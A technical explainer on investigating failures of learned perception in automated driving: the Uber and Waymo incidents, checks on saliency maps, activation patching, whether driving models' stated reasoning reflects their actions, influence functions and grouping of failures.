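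The recording shows that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash. The component failure was in classification. The software kept changing her class and never settled on "pedestrian". The NTSB attributes both the wrong classes and the wrong predicted paths to a design that did not allow for jaywalkers. This explains the paths better than the classes. By the agency's own description, the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for anyone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, so the design does not explain why it never classified her as one. Darkness is also a weak explanation, because most of the classifications came from lidar, which supplies its own light. The bicycle at her side is a more likely reason, but confirming this would require testing the classifier and its training data.

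The system's design turned this component failure into a crash. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. An object classed as "other" had no assumed destination, so the software treated it as stationary. The software therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across several lanes as a new, stationary object. Uber had limited how hard the car could brake, and when avoiding a collision would have required harder braking, the software suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, without alerting the operator when that second began. Uber had also set up the car to switch off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

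The recorded speeds allow a rough counterfactual test. Within Uber's limits on braking, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was that far away about 2.2 seconds before the impact. A correct path prediction at 2.5 seconds would therefore have left just enough room to stop, if the brakes had responded without delay. When the software recognised the emergency at 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres away. Full braking on that road would have stopped it in about 21 metres under ideal conditions. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed. The limits on braking therefore affected how severe the crash was, even though the classifier had already failed.

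Two simulations support this account, but both have limitations. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph, slightly above the 43 mph limit of its pedestrian braking. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed how the software combined sensor data, kept tracking history and handled emergencies, so we can't tell from this result which change was necessary.

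Uber's organisation also contributed to the crash. The operator spent about a third of her driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. A few months earlier, the company had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against inattention as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not mention the classifier in this statement. That is reasonable for an agency that aims to prevent similar crashes, since Uber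 was testing unfinished software and had to expect it to fail. An engineer trying to repair the classifier would learn more from the timeline.

### What was knowable before the crash

Until the last 1.5 seconds, the software registered an object in another lane, but anyone who reads the timeline knowing the outcome sees a person walking into the path of a car. An investigator can avoid this kind of hindsight by asking what evidence the developer had before the event. Uber's operators told the investigators that they regularly encountered jaywalkers during tests, and the company trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. Uber could have foreseen before the fatal crash that someone would cross away from a crosswalk.

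The one-second suppression of braking is harder to judge. Uber introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason and endanger the people behind, but it looks indefensible in light of this crash. To judge it fairly, we would need to know how often false alarms would have caused hard braking at 45 mph, the maximum test speed at the time. Uber removed the suppression after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Reconstructing one crash gives no information about other accidents that a safeguard may have prevented.

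### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, learned of it from a media report and opened an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). In Texas, officials counted at least 19 such incidents after the school year began (Reuters, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). Waymo said none of the incidents involved a collision (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). In December the company recalled 3,067 cars to update their software.

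On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, in clear weather and daylight. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car approached from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop, and then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Several human drivers passed it while the Waymo car waited. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past.

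In March 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and its account was explicitly preliminary, although the trade magazine *School Bus Fleet* headlined its article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The agent's answer probably passes the but-for test, since the car had stopped and would presumably have stayed stopped if the agent had answered "Yes". But an investigator who considered only the agent's error would not explain why the car had to query the agent in broad daylight, or why one wrong answer was enough to send it past a bus with its stop arms still out.

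So far, the evidence establishes little about the learned component. The car stopped, so its software had probably detected something that required caution, and its question to a remote agent suggests that it was uncertain about the bus or its signals. Without the internal outputs, nobody can tell whether the detector missed the stop arms or found them with a low score. The evidence about the system's design is firmer. Waymo routed a safety-critical question to the agent, and the car acted on the agent's wrong answer. The preliminary account leaves open how Waymo trained the agent, what the agent could see and how much time they had. These organisational factors may matter as much as the agent's mistake.

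The incidents continued after the recall. A Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added that event to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem. That is probably right, but to find out what the recall missed, investigators need to establish which software version each car was running and whether the later incidents have the same cause as the earlier ones. The update may have fixed one cause and left another, such as the reliance on remote agents.

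Engineers with access to the January log could test part of this with little effort. The car stood still until the answer arrived, so a replay remains realistic up to that moment. They could replay the log with the answer changed to "Yes", then with no answer at all, and see whether the car stays where it is. They could then use the logs of the earlier incidents to count how many involved a remote agent. If most did not, correcting the agents' mistakes would not prevent most incidents of this kind.

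## Tracing a failure into the network and its training data

Replays and edited images can show that low contrast made the detector miss the cyclist at dusk, but not which part of the network reacted to the low contrast or which training images caused that weakness. Engineers search the network using heatmaps, named concepts and changes to its internal values. They search the training data by estimating how each example affected the output. Most of these methods only identify a possible cause, and testing it means changing the network or the data and looking at the result.

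### What a heatmap measures

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours each pixel of an image by its estimated importance for one output. The engineer must first choose that output, which is harder for a missed object than for a detected one. The missed cyclist had a candidate box with a score of 0.40, so that score is the natural choice. If the network had proposed no box there, the engineer would need to choose a position in the output where a box should have been, and different positions can give different maps.

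The simplest heatmap is the gradient of the score S with respect to the pixels x, written E(x) = ∂S/∂x. A program runs the image through the network, then works backwards from the score through the layers and calculates how much the score would change per unit of change in each pixel. Three common variants modify this calculation:

- Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one, then multiply the average by the difference between the two.
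- Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at many of the steps on the way back, which produces crisp maps.
- GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of feature maps, which are grids of values that show where in the image each learned filter responded. GradCAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part.

A gradient measures a causal effect, but only that of an infinitesimal change to a single pixel. The engineer wants to know the effect of a van hiding a whole wheel, which changes thousands of pixels. The score may also have levelled off, so that small changes to the wheel have almost no effect even though removing it entirely would. A heatmap is therefore only a prediction about larger changes, and testing it requires covering the wheel and running the network again.

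### Sanity checks on heatmaps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a heatmap's convincing look can be worthless as evidence about the network. Heatmaps often look convincing because they trace the outline of the object, but a simple edge detector, which uses no network or training, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of some popular methods.

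They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that hardly changes can't depend on it. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

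The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random. For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so an engineer judging by eye would have accepted a heatmap from a network that could no longer identify birds.

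Later work weakened some of these conclusions. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When the test images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues objected that the structural similarity index, which is usually used to compare heatmaps, gives the best result to pure noise because noise never resembles the original. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them won't either, so a good heatmap should stay partly the same. In their comparison, guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation but clearly beat the gradient methods at predicting which regions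 lower the score when blurred.

Binder and colleagues argue against using the randomisation test to rank methods, though they do not dispute that a heatmap should depend on the weights. A method that fails the test is suspect, but passing is weak evidence in its favour because noise passes too. Current practice is close to this view. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still applies the test but leaves out the structural similarity index because of Binder's result. The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes reporting the result of at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

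For object detectors, the choice of network may matter more than the choice of heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four gradient-based methods on three detectors and scored by eye how much the maps changed under random weights. All four methods scored the maximum of 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on the older SSD. On Faster R-CNN, two forms of guided backpropagation scored only 1, because they produced a checkerboard pattern with or without training. The sample was 15 images, and all three detectors are several years old. An investigator should therefore repeat the randomisation test on the detector that failed rather than rely on a method's reputation.

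The usual faithfulness test covers the highlighted pixels and measures how far the score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists several choices that affect the result, including the size of the covered patches and what fills them. Covered images also look unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods on such tests.

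For a single failure, an engineer can avoid much of this by treating the heatmap as a list of places to test. If the map highlights the cyclist's front wheel, the engineer covers the wheel and, separately, as a control, a patch of the same size that the map doesn't highlight. The heatmap saves some searching, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Clustering the heatmaps of many failures to find common causes has the same weakness as relying on a single heatmap, because any errors in the maps carry over into the clusters.

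### Looking for named concepts

A heatmap shows where in the image the score is sensitive, but not what the network recognised there. A bright front wheel could mean that the network responds to wheels, to circles or to anything dark near the road. Concept-based analysis starts from a named idea instead and looks for it in the network's features. For "wheel", the steps are:

1. Collect image patches that show wheels and similar patches that don't.
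2. Run both groups through the network and record the activations, meaning the values that one layer produces.
3. Fit a straight boundary that separates the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the concept vector for "wheel".
4. Check the boundary on new patches, and compare it with boundaries fitted to random groups of images.
5. Calculate how much the cyclist's score would change if the layer's activations moved slightly in the direction of the vector.

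The fourth step can show that the layer contains information about wheels, but the network may never use it. The fifth step better indicates whether the network uses it, though it has the same limits as any gradient. The vector may also represent something that appears alongside wheels. For example, it may represent asphalt if all the wheel patches include asphalt and the others don't.

Another approach is to build the concepts into the detector. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, begins with an example in which a modern detector no longer finds a pedestrian right in front of the car once the image contains some salt-and-pepper noise. To make such misses interpretable, Feifel changed the architecture and the loss so that features of the same body part lie close together and features of different parts lie far apart. The detector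 compares image features with stored vectors for body parts, so an engineer investigating a miss can check which similarities were low. Feifel trained the detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and found that it adapted successfully to real scenes.

This removes the need to search for concepts afterwards, provided the list contains the relevant ones. A detector organised around heads, torsos and legs might miss the cyclist because of the bicycle, for which it may have no vector. The names also describe what the developer intended each vector to represent, which may differ from what it responds to. An engineer can test whether the "leg" vector responds only to legs by covering legs and other things and comparing the similarities.

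### The feature-map experiment of 2019

In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues looked inside a pedestrian detector to see what can be learned from a test set with partly hidden people (*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*). They required the detector to find people even when street furniture or a pushchair hides part of the body. They argued that measuring a pass rate on images of such people, by counting misses and false alarms, would not reveal what caused each prediction.

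They trained SqueezeNet, a small network from 2016, on CityPersons, a set of street scenes with labelled pedestrians. They traced activations back to the image to look for feature maps that respond to the lower body, and checked these maps statistically on 383 test images from Munich. They counted a feature map as active for a pedestrian's lower body if its mean value was higher in the lower part of the person's bounding box than over the whole image. Finally, they masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian and repeated the measurement.

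The published results cover ten feature maps from different layers. The selected maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the pedestrians were fully visible, and in 5% to 25% when their lower halves were masked. Burton and colleagues conclude that the network has learned features for particular body parts, and they mention "undue focus on lower body" as the kind of weakness that a test set can fail to reveal.

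Some of the ten maps appear to be copies of others, which makes the evidence slightly weaker. In the standard SqueezeNet, the layers named "concat" only place the outputs of two earlier layers side by side. Judging by the channel numbers, two of the ten entries repeat maps listed under another layer, and a third is a shrunken copy. The repeated maps have the same percentages as the originals for visible pedestrians but different ones for masked pedestrians, 5% and 25% in one pair. Burton and colleagues do not explain the difference.

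A more serious problem is that the mask removes all detail from the region where they measured the activation. A feature map that responds to any edge or texture would also be active on visible legs and inactive on a blank patch. To show that the maps respond to legs in particular, the experiment would need comparisons, such as masking the upper half or replacing the legs with an equally detailed piece of street. The search that selected the maps makes a response to legs plausible, but the drop from about 80% to 20% adds less support than its size suggests.

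Even if the maps do respond to legs, the experiment doesn't show whether the detector needs those maps. The researchers changed the image and recorded how the maps responded, but they did not alter the maps to see whether the detections changed. The published percentages are compatible with either answer. The network might find people mainly by their heads and shoulders, with the leg maps contributing almost nothing to the score. In that case, there would be no undue focus on the lower body, and retraining to correct it would be wasted effort. If the detections do depend on the leg maps, a pedestrian whose legs are hidden behind a parked car is at particular risk.

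### Removing or replacing an activation

To find out whether a detection depends on a feature map, an engineer has to change that map and keep everything else, including the image, the same. One way to do this is ablation, which means setting an activation to zero or to its average value. For the 2019 detector, the engineer would show the network fully visible pedestrians, set one leg map to zero, let the later layers run as usual and count how many people the detector now misses. Ablating other maps with similar average activity shows how many misses to expect from any disturbance of that size.

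The other common intervention, activation patching, copies values from one run into another. Suppose that brightening the image of the cyclist raises the score from 0.40 to 0.52. The engineer wants to know which feature map carries this improvement:

1. Run the brightened image and save all activations.
2. Run the original dark image, but replace one feature map with the saved version from the bright run.
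3. Let the remaining layers calculate the score from this mixture.
4. Repeat the procedure for each map, and then for groups of maps.
5. Reverse it, by copying maps from the dark run into the bright one.

If replacing map A raises the score to 0.49 and replacing map B raises it to 0.41, map A carries about three quarters of the effect of the extra light. If putting the dark version of map A into the bright run also brings the score below the threshold of 0.50, the engineer has good evidence that low contrast caused the miss through this map. (The scores are invented, like the rest of the case.)

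Only interventions of this kind test causation inside the network. A map that is active whenever the detector finds a cyclist may cause the detection, or earlier features may cause both. The two cases look the same in every recording of an undisturbed network, but changing the map distinguishes them, because the score moves only if the map is a cause.

Interventions can still mislead. The map may never be zero in normal operation, so setting it to zero can lower the score simply because later layers receive unusual values. Patching avoids some of this problem by using values from a real run, though the mixture of two runs may also be unusual. If two maps both respond to wheels, ablating one may have little effect because the other still responds, so the engineer has to ablate them together as well as singly. The result also holds only for this trained network.

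Researchers have carried this approach furthest in language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew attribution graphs for single outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the network, built from features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, discarded the weak links and labelled what remained by hand. For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. To test the graph, they replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

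The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its developers tried, by their own estimate. That is a respectable rate for research, where people can choose the examples that work, but an investigator has to explain a particular failure and would have to expect no usable graph in most cases. The graph also describes a substitute model that only approximates the original, so it remains a hypothesis until someone repeats the intervention in the original model.

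### When a driving system states its reasons

Some newer driving systems, called vision-language-action models, take camera images, write a short piece of reasoning such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then output a planned path. Investigators cannot always read this text instead of tracing a failure through the network, because the text may not be a reliable account of what produced the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, describes some designs that derive the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend explicitly on the text.

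Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by keeping the images fixed, replacing the model's reasoning with an edited version and measuring how far the driving path moved. Some edits changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless characters. Any change of wording might move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared each model's result with how far its path moved when they blanked the cameras.

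Two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted mostly to whether text was present. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path by about 16% of the yardstick on average, while changing its meaning moved it by only about 3%. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 was more sensitive to meaning. The three edits that changed the decision moved its path by 14% to 19% of the yardstick.

Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak, which fits AutoVLA and ORION but is less clearly right for Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking the cameras is a drastic intervention, so a fifth of its effect need not be small. The most effective edit moved the end of the planned path about two metres more than a paraphrase did. If much of that were sideways, it would shift the car by more than half a lane.

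They also compared the direction named in the model's own, unedited reasoning with the side on which the planned path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of recordings. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. One reason may be that its reasoning often describes small moves, such as a nudge around a stopped truck. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it was pointing, which the test would count as a contradiction. But a bend doesn't easily explain why the typical end of the path differed by only one centimetre between scenes with "left" in the reasoning and scenes with "right".

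The two tests rank the models differently. AutoVLA's text usually matches its path but has little influence on it, while Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence but describes the path badly. The text needs both properties before an investigator can treat it as a record of causes. Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that the model had given as its reason. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre that the reasoning described.

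Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make a related distinction between reasoning that improves driving and reasoning that faithfully reflects how the model decided. When people rated the reasoning of a current driving model, higher ratings did not consistently go with better paths. Further training made the reasoning 4% to 18% more faithful than two standard methods did, which suggests that developers can influence faithfulness. For now, a sentence such as "no cyclist ahead" in the log is a clue about what the system may have missed, and an investigator has to test it like any other clue.

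### Estimating the influence of a training example

An intervention in the network can show that a feature map reacted badly to low contrast, but not how training produced that map. Leave-one-out retraining directly tests whether a particular training image contributed, by removing the image, training the detector again and comparing the cyclist's score with the original. Doing this for all 100,000 training images would take 100,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the result instead.

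Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics for this purpose. They ask how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more in training. For a training example z and a test example t, the answer is

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

All terms refer to the trained weights:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It gives the direction and strength with which this example pulls on the weights. An example that the network already fits perfectly has almost no pull.
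- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the pull count for more in directions where the other examples put up little resistance.
- ∇L(t) is the gradient of the loss on the test example. It translates the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on that example.

Removing one of n examples is the same as reducing its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −influence(z, t)/n. For example, a toy model with a single weight predicts the same number for all ten training examples. Its loss is half the squared error, so the best prediction is their average, 5. One training example has the value 14, and the test example has the value 2. The Hessian is 1, the training gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, and the test gradient is 5 − 2 = 3, so the influence is 27. Removing the training example should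 therefore lower the test loss by 2.7. The average without it is 4, and the test loss actually falls by 2.5, from 4.5 to 2.0. The estimate is close but not exact because it is a linear extrapolation.

A training image can influence a prediction without resembling the image being classified. Koh and Liang found correctly labeled images of handwritten digits that lowered the network's confidence about another image of the same digit, because the two images were very different as inputs to the network. A search for the training images most similar to the missed cyclist would not find such cases.

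For a detector with ten million weights, the Hessian would have 10¹⁴ entries. Koh and Liang calculate only its effect on one gradient at a time, without writing out the full matrix. Their derivation assumes that training reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. The loss of a real network doesn't have this shape, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum.

Newer estimators use other approximations. TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained network as linear in its weights, compresses each example's gradient by random projection, and averages the results over several trained networks. To apply any of these methods to a missed object, the engineer can replace the test loss with the score of the cyclist's candidate box. The sign of the result needs care because papers define it differently. In Koh and Liang's convention, a positive influence means that the example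 raises the test loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to language, uses a positive score for an example that supports the prediction.

### How well the estimates match retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining on handwritten digits, and the two matched closely for a simple linear classifier. For a small neural network, they removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn, but continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again. This test is easier because it leaves out most of the randomness of training.

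That randomness, which comes from the initial weights and the order of the images, makes the effect of a single image very hard to measure. Suppose the cyclist's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs. If removing one image changes the average score by 0.001, engineers would need about 20,000 runs with the image and 20,000 without it to distinguish the effect from chance. If removing a whole group of images changes the average by 0.05, they would need only about eight runs with the group and eight without it.

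For this reason, many tests remove groups of examples. To compute the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes step by step, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data. They retrain the network on each subset, record its output, and add up the estimated scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the outputs and these sums. A value of 1 means the estimates put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

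Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, reached values close to 1 by predicting what one particular network would have done without certain training examples. Earlier methods predict what an average new network would do. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights and the order of the data so that only the examples can make a difference, then calculate the influence exactly by differentiating through every step of the training run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) and *LoRIF* (2026) instead averaged over many random runs. LoRIF's test of single removals needed 2,550 training runs.

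| Test | Removed examples | Estimator | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, data on concrete (*Distributional Training Data Attribution*) | one at a time | differentiation through training | near 0 for noisy individual runs, approaching 0.9 when averaged over hundreds |
| GPT2-small, a language model (*LoRIF*) | one at a time | LoGRA | 0.36, averaged over 50 runs |
| ResNet-9, small images (Ilyas and Engstrom) | random 1% | earlier methods, including TRAK | 0.25 |
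| ResNet-9, small images (Ilyas and Engstrom) | random 1% | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model (Ilyas and Engstrom) | random 1% | earlier methods | no better than guessing |
| Gemma-2B, a language model (Ilyas and Engstrom) | random 1% | MAGIC | 0.97 |

The rows from different papers are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, and none of the tests involved an object detector. The comparison within *MAGIC* is also somewhat unfair to TRAK, which was not designed to predict the behavior of a single network. Still, a correlation of 0.25 is too low for identifying the training images responsible for a failure.

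Ilyas and Engstrom ask the right question for an investigation, because the detector that missed the cyclist is one particular network. To answer it, investigators need that network's initial weights and the order of its training images, which the developer must have recorded at the time. The method also works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weight given to a training example has a predictable effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth, though engineers can often construct a similar one that is. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise found that whether the estimates are valid depends on how the developer trained the model. If the developer trained the released detector with an unsmooth procedure, a smooth replacement produces a different detector, and exact influences for that detector are only indirect evidence about the released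 one.

Compute is a smaller obstacle. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation for one output takes about as much compute as a training run, and the result can then be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data. That is feasible for one serious accident, but analyzing all 400 misses in the invented test set would take about as much compute as 400 training runs.

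### Label errors

A wrong label often stands out because nothing else in the training data supports it. Engineers can measure this by putting the same example into the formula twice, as z and as t. The result, called self-influence, is large when the network fits an example only because that example was in the training set. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* uses self-influence to find mislabelled digits. People then check the images with the highest self-influence, so even a rough ranking saves work. To estimate how correcting a label would change the cyclist's score, the engineer replaces the gradient for the wrong label with the difference between the gradients for the right and wrong labels.

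In object detection, the most dangerous label error is often a missing box, which makes training treat a person as background. The engineer should calculate the gradient separately for the region where the box is missing, because the same image may contain ten correctly labelled people whose gradients hide the effect.

Self-influence is much less useful if the annotators followed a bad rule. Suppose the labelling guide told them to skip all riders with blurred outlines. The network then learns the rule as if it were correct, and none of the unlabelled riders has unusually high self-influence, because the others are mislabelled in the same way. Their influence on the missed cyclist may still be visible, because they all lower a blurred rider's score. An engineer who keeps finding unlabelled riders at dusk among the most harmful images has a good reason to read the labelling guide.

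### Spurious correlations and missing examples

In a spurious correlation, a feature accompanies the right answer in the training data without being part of it. The suspected dependence on the front wheel would be an example if nearly every training image of a cyclist shows that wheel.

Rankings of single images are poor at finding such a pattern, because thousands of ordinary images each contribute a little. The top of the list tends to contain unusual images with a high loss. It is more informative to start from a suspicion and add up the influence of all images that share the feature. For the wheel, the engineer would proceed as follows:

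1. Cover the wheel in images of cyclists whom the detector finds, and cover an equally large part of the frame or the rider for comparison.
2. If covering the wheel lowers the score much more, look for feature maps that respond to wheels, and ablate them to see whether the detections depend on them.
3. Divide the training images of cyclists into those with a visible wheel and those without, and add up the estimated influence of each group on the missed cyclist's score.
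4. Retrain several times with the balance between the groups changed and the total number of cyclists unchanged, and compare the scores of cyclists with hidden wheels.

The first two steps establish whether this network depends on the wheel, and the fourth whether the training data made it do so. The third is optional and mainly useful for deciding whether the expensive fourth step is worth it. (Retraining appears here as a test of the cause. Whether it also works as a remedy is a separate matter.)

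Ranking the training images by influence can't show which images are missing. If the detector missed the cyclist because the developer collected almost no images of cyclists on unlit roads, other images will still rank highest, perhaps some motorcycles and a few pedestrians in dark coats, and an investigator could easily blame them. One safeguard is to apply the formula to newly recorded images as well, since it can estimate the effect of adding an example as easily as that of removing one. If adding a few hundred new images of cyclists on unlit roads would raise the score far more than removing the motorcycles, the gap in the data is the more likely cause.

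Finding the responsible images also doesn't explain why the developer collected or labelled them that way. Gauerhof (2023), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, proposes explicit links between the products of each development stage. With these links, an engineer could trace the unlabelled riders to a version of the labelling guide, and from there to a requirement that mentioned only pedestrians.

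## Grouping failures and testing what they share

To find out how many of the 400 misses have the same cause as the cyclist at dusk, engineers sort them into failure classes. The misses in each class share a describable property and may share a cause, so engineers then test whether they share a cause. They combine the two approaches by using causal analysis of single cases to suggest what the misses have in common, then measuring how often the detector fails across the test set when that property is present.

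### From one explained miss to a class

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow a similar idea from software testing. Testers define a defect class, such as division by zero, and use it to search for inputs that will make a program fail. Division by zero is a mechanism, so all failures in that class have the same immediate cause. A group such as "missed cyclists at dusk" is defined only by what a person can see in the images. The detector may have missed one cyclist because of the light and another because of a van.

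A claim about a failure class therefore needs more evidence than a claim about a single case. Engineers have to show that the detector misses people who fit the description more often than comparable people who don't, and that the difference is not due to chance. They also have to show that changing the shared property prevents the misses. These tests require a description that can fit detected people as well as missed ones. If the class is "cyclists whom the detector confuses with the background", every member is a failure by definition, so engineers can't meaningfully compare its miss rate with another group's.

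### Grouping by recorded attributes

The easiest way to form groups is to use attributes that are already recorded, such as the time of day or each person's height in pixels. Engineers calculate the miss rate for each value of an attribute and look for values where it is high. Simulators make this easy because they already hold a description of every scene they draw. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes a test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in which researchers placed a pedestrian at different positions in a scene and measured how well a network recognised the pedestrian at each one. As expected, the network did better on near pedestrians than on distant ones. But the results on the left and right were not symmetrical, so distance was not the only influence, possibly because moving a pedestrian also changes the background.

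A model's weaknesses often depend on combinations of conditions, such as cyclists at dusk on wet roads. *VISLIX* (2025), which presents an interactive tool for examining object detectors, mentions DivExplorer and SliceLine, two programs that search for such combinations automatically. Both programs use methods developed to find items that often occur together in a database.

People can also search by eye. Engineers once used a visual analytics tool to study a network that finds pedestrians by labelling each pixel of an image. They plotted each pedestrian's size against how much the network's region overlapped the annotated one. Larger pedestrians generally had better overlap, but some had little. The engineers drew a box around those points to see the images, and found that some of the people counted as pedestrians were riding bicycles.

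From this, the engineers hypothesized that the network does not detect cyclists well enough. They had not proved it, because they had looked only at poor results and did not know how many of the large, well-detected people were also on bicycles. The network may also have detected the riders but included parts of the bicycles with them, which would reduce the overlap even though no rider was missed. To test the hypothesis, the engineers would need the results for all cyclists and for people of similar size on foot.

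### Bicycles or size?

In the invented test set, the detector misses 13% of cyclists and 3% of people on foot. But cyclists tend to appear smaller in the images, perhaps because they ride on the road while many people on foot are on the pavement close to the car. People who appear small are harder to detect whether or not they are on a bicycle. Size is therefore a possible confounder, meaning something that differs between the groups and affects the miss rate by itself.

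To check this, engineers compare cyclists with pedestrians of similar size. They then calculate how many cyclists the detector would miss if it missed cyclists of each size at the same rate as pedestrians of that size.

| Size in the image | Missed on foot | Missed cyclists | Expected missed cyclists at the rates for people on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 180 of 1,800 (10%) | 110 of 600 (18.3%) | 60 |
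| Large | 90 of 7,200 (1.25%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 5 |
| All | 270 of 9,000 (3%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 65 (6.5%) |

If only size mattered, the detector would miss 65 cyclists, or 6.5%. Size accounts for 3.5 points of the 10-point gap in miss rate between cyclists and people on foot. The other 6.5 points, or another 65 missed cyclists, remain unexplained.

The split depends on which group's miss rates the calculation uses. If people on foot had the cyclists' miss rates at each size, the detector would miss 690 of the 9,000, or 7.7%. Size would then explain 5.3 points of the gap, and something else would explain 4.7. The two answers differ because being small raises the miss rate by more points for cyclists than for people on foot. Both are valid, but a report should state which one it uses. Either way, a substantial gap remains after accounting for size, and it appears among both small and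 large figures.

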